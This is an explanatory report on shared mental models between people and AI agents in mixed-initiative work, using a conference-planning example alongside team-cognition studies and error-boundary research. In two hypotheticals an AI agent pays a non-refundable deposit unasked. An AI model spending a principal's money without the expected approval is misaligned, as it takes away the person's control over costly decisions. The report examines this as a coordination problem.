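# Shared Mental Models Between People and AI in Mixed-Initiative Systems

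## Mental models, shared models and mixed initiative

Two collaborators have a shared mental model when their understandings of a task, and of each other, fit together well enough for each to predict what the other will do. Psychologists proposed the idea around 1990 to explain how good teams coordinate when there is no time to talk. Researchers have since applied it to mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and an AI can each start an action, ask a question or take over as the situation requires. Because either can act without instructions, each needs some idea of the other's goals, knowledge and next action.

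Suppose a manager and an AI agent are organising a two-day conference for 200 people. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as email and a web browser. Either of them can search for venues, write to speakers, place provisional holds and pay deposits from the company's account. Two venues are available: a hotel in a business park at the edge of town, for €30,000, and a hall beside the central station, for €45,000. The conference could take place in the second or third week of May, and the keynote speaker has not yet said which week suits him.

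### Mental models

The manager has never seen the agent's code, but she has a rough idea of what it does with an instruction, and she relies on that idea when she decides what to type. Her idea is a mental model, a simplified internal representation that someone uses to explain and predict how a thing works or what someone will do. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) starts from Rouse and Morris's 1986 definition of a mental model as the mechanism that lets people describe a system's purpose, explain its current state and predict its next one.

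Such models leave most things out. In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a review that applies research on teams to AI, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) note that people tend to simplify as far as they can without giving up much performance. The resulting model can be useful even though it is false. One of their examples, from the psychologist Donald Norman, is the user who presses the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit works and takes almost no effort, although it rests on a mistaken idea of how the calculator works.

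Other errors are more serious. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for the version-control program Git to skip. The agent may be able to read them, and the user may then unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. The researchers expect such mistakes to matter more as AI systems act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web.

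A mental model is also different from knowledge of the current situation. Knowing that halls near the station fill up early in May is part of a mental model, while knowing that the central hall is free this morning is not. Andrews and colleagues reserve "model" for lasting knowledge that a person can use to make predictions, and call the temporary understanding of the present that the model produces "situation awareness". They fairly criticize some studies for measuring situation awareness and reporting it as a mental model.

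### What a team's models cover

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that a team works best when its members share models of four things. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, list the contents of each for teams that include an AI, and the list carries over to the conference without much trouble:

- The equipment model covers the tools, their limits and their likely failures. Here that means the booking sites, the shared calendar and the payment system.
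- The task model covers procedures, strategies, contingencies and outside constraints, such as the fact that a speaker's diary can rule out a venue.
- The team interaction model covers roles, channels and the flow of information: who signs contracts, and whether the agent reports every evening or only when something changes.
- The team model covers what the teammates themselves are like, including their skills, habits and preferences. The manager does not read long emails. The agent can compare forty quotes in a minute but cannot walk through a room.

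Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, combined the four models into two. Taskwork, the model of the work itself, covers equipment and task, while teamwork, the model of the collaborators' roles, abilities and habits, covers team interaction and team. They measured the two models separately in 56 pairs of students who flew simulated combat missions. Most later research uses these two models.

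Merging the four categories into two loses some detail. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) object that knowing who on a team has which expertise differs from knowing how its members should communicate, though both count as teamwork. They keep the original four categories and add a fifth for timing. The conference example gives them some support, since a manager and an agent could agree on every task and role and still have different deadlines in mind. For most purposes, though, two categories are enough to locate a misunderstanding.

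### Four senses of "shared"

Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, preferred to avoid the word "shared" because it can mean either held in common, like a belief, or divided, like a dessert. Writers on teams have used the word in both senses and in senses between the two.

Two models are identical if they agree on every item. They overlap if they agree on some items but differ on the rest or leave them out. They are complementary if each contains what the other lacks, so that together they cover the job. They are compatible if the expectations they produce do not conflict, whatever their contents. Cooke and colleagues illustrate compatibility with a surgical team. The nurse could not know everything the surgeon knows and does not need to, but the two need some knowledge in common, and what the nurse knows has to fit what the surgeon knows.

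Identical models are a poor goal even where they are possible. A team exists because the job is too big for one member, and Cooke and colleagues report the view of several theorists that complete overlap would do harm, for instance by encouraging groupthink. If the manager had to absorb all forty venue quotes, she would gain little from the agent. Complementary knowledge alone is not enough, however. The agent may know the hall's cancellation terms while the manager knows that the chief executive might resign in April, and they will never connect the two facts unless each has some idea of what the other knows. Coordination requires compatible models, usually with a modest overlap that lets each party predict the other and know when to ask.

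### Agreement and accuracy

Compatible models can still be wrong. Similarity is how closely collaborators' models match each other, and accuracy is how closely they match the facts, or an expert's judgement used in place of the facts. If the manager and the agent both wrongly think that €45,000 includes catering, they will agree on a plan and overspend. As Mathieu and colleagues put it, "Similarity does not equal quality". Lim and Klein add that a team with a shared but mistaken model may work efficiently towards the wrong priorities with very little conflict. This makes the error hard to notice, because conflict would normally reveal it.

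Accuracy matters more for some items in a shared mental model than for others. Andrews and colleagues mention the custom of passing on the right in a corridor, where any rule works as long as everyone follows the same one. Expectations about an aircraft's flight characteristics, however, need to be accurate. Andrews and colleagues also point out that people adapt to their teammates, whereas parts of an AI's behaviour may be fixed, and the person has to adopt the one correct expectation of those parts. If the agent always lets a hold lapse after 48 hours, a manager who expects it to renew the hold is mistaken.

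The standard for judging a mental model's accuracy is not always obvious. Lim and Klein found that both similarity and accuracy predicted the performance of 71 combat teams in the Singapore army. They measured accuracy by scoring the soldiers against the averaged judgements of three army captains. Experts can't settle whether a central venue is better than a cheap one in this way, because the answer depends on what the manager prefers. The agent's model is accurate on that question if it matches her preference. Whether she prefers the right thing is a matter of value alignment, which we leave aside for now.

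Collaborators can also be wrong about whether they agree. Van Rensburg and colleagues distinguish between sharing a model and perceiving that it is shared, and warn that questionnaires about the perception can indicate agreement where there is none. A manager who has had three pleasant exchanges with an agent may feel well understood with very little evidence.

### Mixed initiative, orders and delegation

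The term "mixed initiative" acquired its present use in interface design during a dispute in the late 1990s over whether users should control software directly or delegate to it. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the question publicly in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects through quick, small, reversible steps with immediately visible effects. He argued that users who control a predictable system can take responsibility for what they do with it. Pattie Maes defended software agents that learn a user's habits and interests, act on their own initiative and keep running while the user does something else. She argued mainly that people would have to delegate because computer networks had become too large and changeable, and people's tasks too many, for anyone to manage everything by hand.

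In the printed version of the debate, Shneiderman added a story about a colleague who had photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that the camera focused on a small area in the middle of the frame, which often contained the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame for having given no instructions, and concluded that using an agent well requires some knowledge of it. The story is also an example of a false mental model of an automatic system.

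Others declined to choose a side. Introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Marti Hearst described a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), called for "an elegant coupling of automated services with direct manipulation", and his essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* speaks of interweaving the two. His test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut analysed each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did one of three things: it waited, it asked, or it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. The user could also call it up or dismiss it at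 any time. (How a system should choose among waiting, asking and acting is a problem in its own right.)

Giving an order is simpler. If the manager types "book the central hall for 12 May", she has already made the choices. The agent needs to know little about her beyond what the sentence means, and she needs to know what the command will do. Full delegation is the opposite extreme. She types "organise the conference" and does not look again until the invitations have gone out. The agent settles every open question using its initial model of her, and if that model is wrong, nothing in the arrangement reveals the error before the money is spent.

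With mixed initiative, the agent may interrupt to report that someone else is about to book the hall, and the manager may interrupt to veto a caterer. This gives them more chances to notice errors. But each needs a working model of the other for as long as the project lasts, including some sense of when the other is likely to act unprompted.

### What it means for an AI to have a model

Saying that an AI has a mental model of something means only that it keeps representations of that thing and that they shape what it does, not that it has humanlike understanding. The team literature allowed for this reading before AI teammates were practical. Cooke and colleagues assumed nothing about the form in which people store knowledge and treated knowledge as something that shows in behaviour. Andrews and colleagues apply the same approach to machines. In their theory, any expectations a system produces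 about its surroundings or teammates count as a model if they can lead to useful action in advance.

By this test, almost any AI has a task model. But Andrews and colleagues observed in 2022 that an AI built for a specific task generally lacks a team model, because it draws no inferences about the people who use it. An agent that records that a manager dislikes long emails, and so writes shorter ones, has the beginnings of a team model.

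They also correct how some engineers use the term "shared mental model". Two robotics projects had described it as something a single robot has. But sharing is a relation between parties, and neither project compared the robot's representations with the person's. A designer can build an AI that models its user in great detail and still not know whether any of that model is shared.

### A notation for who models what

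*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) provides a notation for these models. It defines a model as any mathematical object that encodes, among other things, objectives, the state of the world and how the world may change, in a form from which its holder can derive decisions. The superscript shows what the model describes: the task (\*), the human (H) or the AI (R, for robot). The subscript shows who holds the model, and is omitted when the holder and the subject are the same. The last row of the table is an addition to the paper's notation.

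| Symbol | Model | In the conference |
|---|---|---|
| $M^*$ | The true task, which neither party fully knows | The venues' real terms, the speaker's real diary, what each party can do and is after |
| $M^*_h$ | The task as the person sees it | "The speaker decides the date" |
| $M^*_r$ | The task as the AI represents it | "Venues are scarce, dates are flexible" |
| $M^H$ | The person's model of herself | She wants guests to arrive easily by train |
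| $M^R$ | The AI's model of itself | It can pay deposits; its objective is a low total cost |
| $M^R_h$ | The person's model of the AI | "It will ask before it spends money" |
| $M^H_r$ | The AI's model of the person | "She wants the lowest price" |
| $\widetilde{M}^R_h$ | The AI's second-order model: its estimate of $M^R_h$ | "She expects to be asked first" |

The scheme distinguishes what the AI represents as true of the person, which is part of $M^*_r$, from what it represents her as believing about herself, which is $M^H_r$. Suppose the manager thinks she may sign the catering contract alone, but the finance department withdrew that authority last month in a notice that only the agent has read. An agent that represents the two separately can predict both that she will try to sign and that finance will refuse. Zahedi and colleagues found that most existing systems treat the two as identical,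 and such a system would get one of these predictions wrong.

A second-order model is one party's estimate of what the other believes about it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) marks the AI's version with a tilde to show that it is an approximation, which the system has to learn when it has no direct access to the person's expectations. The estimate is useful because people act on their expectations, right or wrong. The experiments in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) showed that people's choices of action around an agent in a simple grid world partly reveal how they see that agent. A robot could use such choices to detect a person's mistaken view of it and correct that view. It should not simply conform to the view, since the person may expect a plan that the robot cannot carry out or could carry out only very inefficiently.

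The manager also has a second-order model, which includes her belief that the agent knows she avoids early flights. If she is wrong, she won't think to tell it. Such models could be nested indefinitely, but Zahedi and colleagues stop early, arguing that people seldom reason through many levels.

### Preferences, strategies and decisions

The manager and the agent can differ on which outcomes are better, on how to do the work and who does which part, or on what to do now.

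In the first case, the agent is wrong about the manager's preferences. She has asked it to keep costs sensible, and it ranks the business park above the central hall because the park saves €15,000. She would gladly pay the difference, since most of her guests come by train. The error is in $M^H_r$, the agent's model of her. More data about venues would not help, because the agent already has the prices right.

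Now suppose both of them favour the hall. The agent plans to book the venue first and then find speakers for that date. The manager wants to fix the date first, because the keynote speaker can manage only one of the two weeks. Starting with the venue makes sense if halls are scarce, and starting with the date makes sense if the speaker is irreplaceable. But on the same morning the agent may book the hall for the second week of May while the manager offers the speaker the third. They would then have undone each other's work despite wanting the same conference, partly because $M^*_r$ and $M^*_h$ differ and partly because nobody settled who writes to the speaker.

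Finally, suppose they agree on the hall and on settling the date first. The agent has placed a hold for the second week, which seems more likely. The hold lapses at six this evening, the €5,000 deposit is not refundable, and the speaker has still not replied. The agent pays the deposit, but the manager would have waited. Perhaps she thought the speaker was less likely to accept that week than the agent estimated, or perhaps she minds losing €5,000 more than losing the hall. Or she may have had no view on the odds and assumed the agent would ask before spending money, in which case the error is in $M^R_h$, her model of the agent. Each explanation calls for a different repair, but the payment alone doesn't show which one is correct.

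A matching decision also proves little. If the business park is full, an agent that minimises cost and a manager who cares about trains will both book the central hall. Nobody complains, and the agent's model of her stays wrong. Next year, when both venues are free, the agent books the business park.

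## Why collaborators need compatible models

The manager and the agent wanted the same conference but settled on different weeks in May. They faced what game theorists call a coordination problem, in which each party does best by matching the other and there is more than one way to match.

Suppose the manager and the agent both start work on Monday morning, before either can see what the other has done. If both fix the venue first, the result is worth 3 to each. If both fix the date first, it is worth 2 to each, because someone else may book the best hall while they wait for the speaker. If one starts with the venue and the other with the date, they undo each other's work and the result is worth 0 to each. The agent's payoffs are scores on its objective. The manager's payoff comes first in each cell.

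| | Agent: venue first | Agent: date first |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: venue first | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Manager: date first | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the parties have identical preferences. Let $p$ be the probability, in the manager's view, that the agent will start with the venue. If she starts with the venue too, she can expect $3p$. If she starts with the date, she can expect $2(1-p)$. Venue first is the better choice only if

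$$3p > 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.4.$$

The same threshold applies to the agent's estimate of her.

Now suppose the manager's previous assistant always began by ringing the speaker. She expects the agent to do the same and puts $p$ at 0.3. Starting with the venue is then worth 0.9 to her and starting with the date 1.4, so she writes to the speaker. Most of her past events in the agent's records began with a booking, so the agent puts the probability that she will start with the venue at 0.9. For the agent, starting there is worth 2.7 and starting with the date 0.2, so it books the hall. Each made the best choice given its expectations, but the result is worth nothing. More information about preferences would not have helped, because each already had the other's preferences right. A second-order model might have helped, because if the agent had represented the manager as expecting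 it to start with the date, it could have predicted what she would do.

Preferences affect how much the expectations matter. If venue first is worth $a$ and date first is worth $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. If the value of venue first rises from 3 to 18, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and a manager would start with the date only if she were nearly certain that the agent would too. But the threshold never reaches zero as long as a mismatch is worth nothing. Correct expectations also don't guarantee the better result. If each correctly expects the other to start with the date, they get 2 each, and neither can do better by switching alone.

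The manager could often solve this problem with one message, such as "I'm doing the venue first". She gains nothing by misleading the agent, so it could take her at her word. But a conference involves hundreds of such choices, each message takes some of her attention, and somebody has to notice that there is a choice to discuss. Compatible models matter most where communicating takes the most effort. *Cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of shared mental models to Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who noticed in 1990 that expert teams could coordinate without communicating directly.

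### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu and colleagues tested the idea with their 56 pairs of students in the flight simulator. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports that pairs with more similar models, of either taskwork or teamwork, later worked together better and performed better. Once the researchers accounted for "process", their word for what members do together, such as planning and coordinating, similarity no longer predicted performance. One would expect this from the coordination argument, since correctly predicting a partner is useful only if it changes what one does.

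*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies covering 3,738 groups. It examined "team cognition", which includes both shared mental models and members' knowledge of who knows what. Team cognition had a correlation with team performance of .38 after correction for measurement error and .33 before it, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The corrected correlation was higher when somebody rated the team's performance (.44) than when researchers used an objective score such as the number of targets destroyed (.31), possibly because raters give teams some credit for looking well coordinated.

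DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also asked whether team cognition helps predict performance beyond other features of a team. Cohesion and process together accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the flight-simulator result, in which the whole effect came through process. One possible reason is that most studies measure process by what members visibly do and say, so they record little when someone silently anticipates a partner's next move.

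*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2010 analysis to 107 studies and 7,778 teams. Because it started from the same studies, it is an update rather than an independent check. The overall correlation was moderate, at .35, and an estimated 80% of the true correlations across different settings lie between .16 and .54, which is unusually consistent for research on teams. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of .35 means that about 61 of every 100 teams in the better half for team cognition are also in the better half for performance, compared with 50 by chance.

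If similar models help most when there is no time to talk, they should matter most to "action teams" such as combat crews and surgical teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted this, but the results only partly supported it. Shared models were more strongly associated with better process in action teams than in teams that mainly make decisions (.33 against .15), but less strongly associated with better performance (.25 against .40).

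The correlation Niler and colleagues found for team cognition was lower in teams whose members worked at different times (.22) than in teams that worked simultaneously (.36), although only six studies covered the first kind. They had expected cognition to matter more in dispersed teams, whose members cannot look up and see what a colleague is doing. They suggest that shared documents and message logs may partly replace shared models in these teams. Their alternative explanation is that teams in the same place do more urgent work, for which cognition matters more, but the 2010 figures for action teams give it little support. A manager and an agent who exchange written messages hours apart are more like the dispersed teams, so a well-kept shared record might reduce how much each has to predict.

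### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation of .35 could have several causes. Compatible models may improve performance. Success may improve the models, if teams that do well stay together and learn more about each other. A third factor, such as ability, may also produce both, since able people tend to understand a task correctly, and so agree about it, and also tend to perform it well. Niler and colleagues leave open whether cognition improves performance or the reverse, but note that many of their studies were experimental or followed teams over time.

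Mathieu and colleagues related the pairs' models to their later performance in the flight simulator, which makes it harder to argue that the performance produced the models. A common cause could still explain the link, such as both students in a pair having played a lot of flight games. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found almost the same correlation in experiments (.35) as in other studies (.36). This is mildly reassuring, but an experiment supports a causal claim about models only if the experimenter changed the models and nothing else that could affect performance.

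Publication bias is a smaller worry, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take 396 unpublished studies with null results to bring their overall figure down to .05. A more serious limitation for this report is that the teams were all human. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, found no study that had quantitatively linked shared mental models to performance in teams of people and AI.

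The coordination game and the correlations therefore only partly support each other. The game proves that expectations can decide the outcome between parties with identical preferences, but it does not show how often real work has that structure. The correlations come from real teams, but they cannot isolate the effect of expectations.

### Knowing who knows what

Some psychologists think that the emphasis on sharing is misplaced. A team has specialists so that its members don't all have to learn the same things. They do need access to each other's knowledge, so each must know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" for this arrangement in the 1980s. It combines the knowledge that individual members hold alone with a shared awareness of who knows what. Moreland and colleagues later used it to explain why groups that trained together did better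 than groups whose members had trained separately.

The 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus strongly supports this account. It separated studies of shared models, which measured how similar or accurate members' models were, from studies of transactive memory, or knowing who knows what. Transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance than shared models did, and the difference was much larger for process. The table gives the corrected correlations. Its last two rows divide the transactive memory studies by type of measure, and some studies contribute to both rows.

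| | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | .29 | .32 |
| Knowing who knows what | .62 | .44 |
| – measures of specialization only | .55 | .35 |
| – broad measures | .68 | .47 |

The last two rows call for some caution. The broad measures cover whether members have divided up the knowledge, whether they trust each other's expertise, and whether they coordinate well. A team that says it coordinates well will score highly on coordination, so part of the .68 may come from measuring the same thing twice. With the narrower measures, the performance advantage over shared models shrinks to .35 against .32, though the process advantage remains large. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also warn that the two research traditions used different methods, samples and settings. Only four of the 65 studies examined both kinds of cognition in the same teams.

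A defender of shared mental models can accept most of this objection. Compatible models don't have to be identical, so evidence that a good division of knowledge works better than similarity supports compatibility over identity.

The parties cannot divide the directory between them, because their pictures of who is responsible for what have to agree. Such a picture is a model of teamwork. Suppose the keynote speaker needs a visa. The manager assumes that the agent is checking the entry rules, since it can read any government website. The agent has a record that her office handles speakers' travel. Both know how to find out about visas, but neither checks the rules. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus speculate that knowing who knows what may be more useful to teams that also have similar models, because the similarity lets them coordinate without discussion.

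### Cognition as interaction

A more radical criticism comes from Nancy Cooke, who was first author on *Measuring Team Knowledge*, and her colleagues. They came to doubt that the knowledge in members' heads was the right thing to study. *Interactive team cognition* (2013) argues that team cognition is an activity, not a property or product of the team, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team and cannot separate it from its context.

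The conference shows the appeal of this. The hold on the central hall lapses at six. At twenty to six, the speaker writes to the manager that he can come in the second week. She and the agent may have excellent models of the hall, the deposit and each other, but the booking depends on whether she forwards the message to the agent in the next twenty minutes. A questionnaire about their models, completed the previous Monday, would not capture whether she does. And a habit of forwarding every reply from the speaker at once would save the booking even if neither of them had thought about why.

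Cooke's *Team Cognition as Interaction* (2015) presents research in support of the theory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *The Secret of Building Successful Teams*, teams of strangers tend to do worse than teams with long experience together, however well they know the task. Experienced members have learned whom to give information to, whom to ask for it, and when. The theory also calls for different methods. The procedure in *Team coordination dynamics*, for example, does not require comparing what individual team members know. Researchers observed three-person drone crews over two sessions and tracked moment-to-moment fluctuations in their coordination. Some people returned to the same crew for the second session and others joined a different one, and the researchers introduced unexpected "roadblocks" to test how stable the coordination was.

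A defender of shared mental models should accept much of this criticism. A team benefits from its models only when somebody acts on them, which is also the natural reading of the flight-simulator result. A single measurement of similarity soon goes out of date. Some coordination probably rests on routine, without anyone predicting what their partner will do.

The finding about strangers is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have worked together for a long time have practised interacting, but they have also learned what their colleagues are like. Knowing whom to tell, and when, is part of a teamwork model. The comparison shows that taskwork knowledge is not enough, which both sides believe. Niler and colleagues provide a more direct test. They expected cognition to matter less to performance in teams with a long history, because those teams would have routines to fall back on. But the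 correlation between cognition and performance was almost the same in teams that had worked together for hours (.31) and in teams that had worked together for years (.30).

The disagreement depends on what would happen if someone's expectations changed while the pattern of interaction stayed the same, or the reverse. Suppose an overnight software update makes the agent pay deposits without asking. On Tuesday morning the messages, channels and history are the same as on Monday, but the manager's model of the agent is now false, and the next deposit will go wrong. Someone who studies only the interaction can describe the breakdown after it happens, but knowing what the manager expects would let them predict it and prevent it by telling her about the update.

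### Tool or teammate

The remaining objection is to the comparison with human teams. Ben Shneiderman, who defended direct manipulation in the debate with Pattie Maes, has more recently argued against designing AI systems as teammates at all. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2021), by a committee studying military uses of AI, reports his case and replies to it. Shneiderman thinks that designers may be unable to keep the promise of a perfect teammate, and that this promise will deceive and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person's goals and the person remains in control.

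The committee found that the AI systems of the time fell well short of what a good teammate must do, but it still considered the comparison useful, partly because it gives designers a goal. Armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human. The committee defined team members by function, and an AI system qualifies if it can work interdependently and with some autonomy. A soldier may depend on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not teammates because they have no capabilities that are interdependent with the soldier's and no shared understanding. People who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. The committee rejected the assumption that being a teammate makes an AI system the person's equal in responsibility or authority.

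Shneiderman's worry is itself about mental models. Someone who hears the word "teammate" may expect the agent to notice that she is anxious about the budget, or to speak up when a plan seems unwise, because a human colleague would. If the agent does neither, she has formed a false model of it from the word. The defender should concede this, and also that results from human teams do not transfer automatically. Schmutz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of AI teammates, say many of the AI "team members" in experiments are better viewed as tools.

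But the argument for compatible models still holds if the agent is a tool with no payoffs of its own. The coordination game then becomes a decision for one person, and the manager should still start with the venue only if she thinks the agent will do so with probability above 0.4. Shneiderman's colleague with the autofocus camera had a similar problem, since the pictures depended on where he pointed the camera and on what it would then do. If anything, a tool makes the manager's side of the problem harder. A human colleague who saw her writing to the speaker would probably put off booking the hall, but a tool that always starts with the venue will book it regardless, so only she can adjust.

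## What the person must know about the AI

To adjust to the agent, the manager needs a model of it, $M^R_h$, that covers what it can do, where it fails, what it is trying to do and what it will do unasked. For example, she might know that it can read a contract in Dutch, that it often gets wheelchair access wrong, that it ranks venues by total cost, and that it will pay a deposit at six o'clock to stop a hold from lapsing.

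A person can understand one aspect of an AI without understanding the others. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish knowledge of how an AI processes information from knowledge of where its abilities and the person's complement each other. They propose this framework without testing it, but *From Use to Oversight* describes a relevant experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People who had read how the system worked understood it better and found it more usable, yet their letters contained more grammatical errors. The sample is small, but the result suggests that understanding how a system works does not by itself make people better at catching its mistakes.

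### What an error boundary is worth

An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the agent has collected ten items of information about each of forty venues. Of the 400 items, 300 are prices and 100 are accessibility claims such as "step-free entrance". The agent is right on all of the prices and 60 of the accessibility claims, which is 90% of the items. An error that reaches the guests counts as a loss of 8 for the manager. A phone call to the venue counts as a loss of 1 and catches any error.

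| What she checks | Checks, per item | Missed errors, per item | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.10 × 8 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Accessibility claims only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prices only | 0.75 | 0.10 × 8 = 0.80 | 1.55 |

A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. If the manager knows only that the agent is 90% accurate, the chance is 10% for every item, and she should accept everything. If she knows the boundary, the chance is zero for prices and 40% for accessibility claims. Checking only the accessibility claims saves her 0.55 per item compared with accepting everything, or 220 over the whole list. But if she has the boundary backwards and phones about prices instead, she does worse than if she had accepted everything.

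Knowing the boundary helps the manager as much as removing more than two thirds of the agent's errors would. If the errors fell at random, the agent would have to be right on 96.9% of items for the manager to accept everything with a loss as low as 0.25.

### Which boundaries people can learn

In the example, the boundary follows a label that the manager can read. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people discover a boundary for themselves. Participants decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the participant could accept it or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if Marvin was more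 than 80% likely to be right.

Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defects at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects without help. To earn a high score, workers had to use the feedback after each choice to learn when Marvin was wrong. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the remaining results may overstate how well people learn.

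One worker had to learn that Marvin was wrong about small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. Later she made the mistake again on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to reliably distrust Marvin on small circles of any colour. Her early model of Marvin's errors was too narrow, but a model can also be too broad, as when someone stops trusting Marvin on all small objects.

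The researchers varied the boundary's parsimony, which is how simply it can be described. People scored higher when Marvin failed on objects that were, for example, red and square than when it failed on objects that were either red and square or small and round. The researchers also varied dimensionality, the number of features a person can see in each object. Scores generally fell as the number of features rose, because there were more possible boundaries to consider. For a given number of features, though, scores rose when a single condition named more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

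Stochasticity is how loosely the errors follow the rule. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the description, whether on 100%, 85% or 70% of them, the share of people making the best choice rose over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, the share stayed near one half. The payoffs may explain part of this. For objects that did not fit, accepting was still the better choice, but it earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4, and a person who had just lost 16 cents could easily conclude that Marvin was unreliable everywhere.

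Bansal and colleagues concluded that the choice between AI systems should depend on more than accuracy. If two systems are about equally accurate, the one with simpler and more regular errors is the better partner, and a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for an error boundary that people can learn.

### When an update moves the boundary

A boundary that someone has learned can change overnight. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned. If $h_1$ is the old system and $h_2$ the new one, the compatibility of the update is

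$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The measure excludes errors that remain from the old system, because users have had a chance to learn about them.

Suppose an update raises the agent's accuracy from 90% to 95%. It now gets every accessibility claim right but one price in fifteen wrong. The manager still phones about accessibility and trusts the prices. Her checks cost 0.25 per item and find no errors, while the new errors cost 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. Her total rises from 0.25 to 0.65, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes and the update's compatibility is high, at 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. Once she learns the new boundary, she should stop checking, since an error rate of one in fifteen does not justify a phone call. Her total is then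 0.40, still more than before the update, because the old errors were easier to catch, though more numerous.

Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on the assembly-line platform. According to a shorter account, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers first learned Marvin's boundary, and then the researchers changed it. Teams performed worse with a more accurate but incompatible Marvin than with no update, because workers had to relearn the boundary. Compatible updates improved performance.

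The researchers also tested ordinary training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy was to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda D.$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, and $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old system got right. A larger $\lambda$ gives the user fewer unpleasant surprises but usually makes the system somewhat less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) tailored the loss to individual users, since an error matters little to someone who never meets that kind of case. This improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

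These experiments are now dated. Marvin gave yes-or-no answers about objects with a few visible features, whereas a language model answers questions on almost anything, and nobody can list the features that separate its successes from its failures. Later researchers replaced the assembly line with reviews, photographs, exam questions and project briefs, but they have not settled the original question. As recently as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* observed that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

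### Telling people where the AI fails

Developers often know some of a system's weak points and could tell users about them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They argue that fixing the failures instead requires new data, which can be scarce and expensive, and that fixing one failure often causes another.

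One study tested 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions on the items where the AI was weak. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of the five items in one weak category and one of the five in the other.

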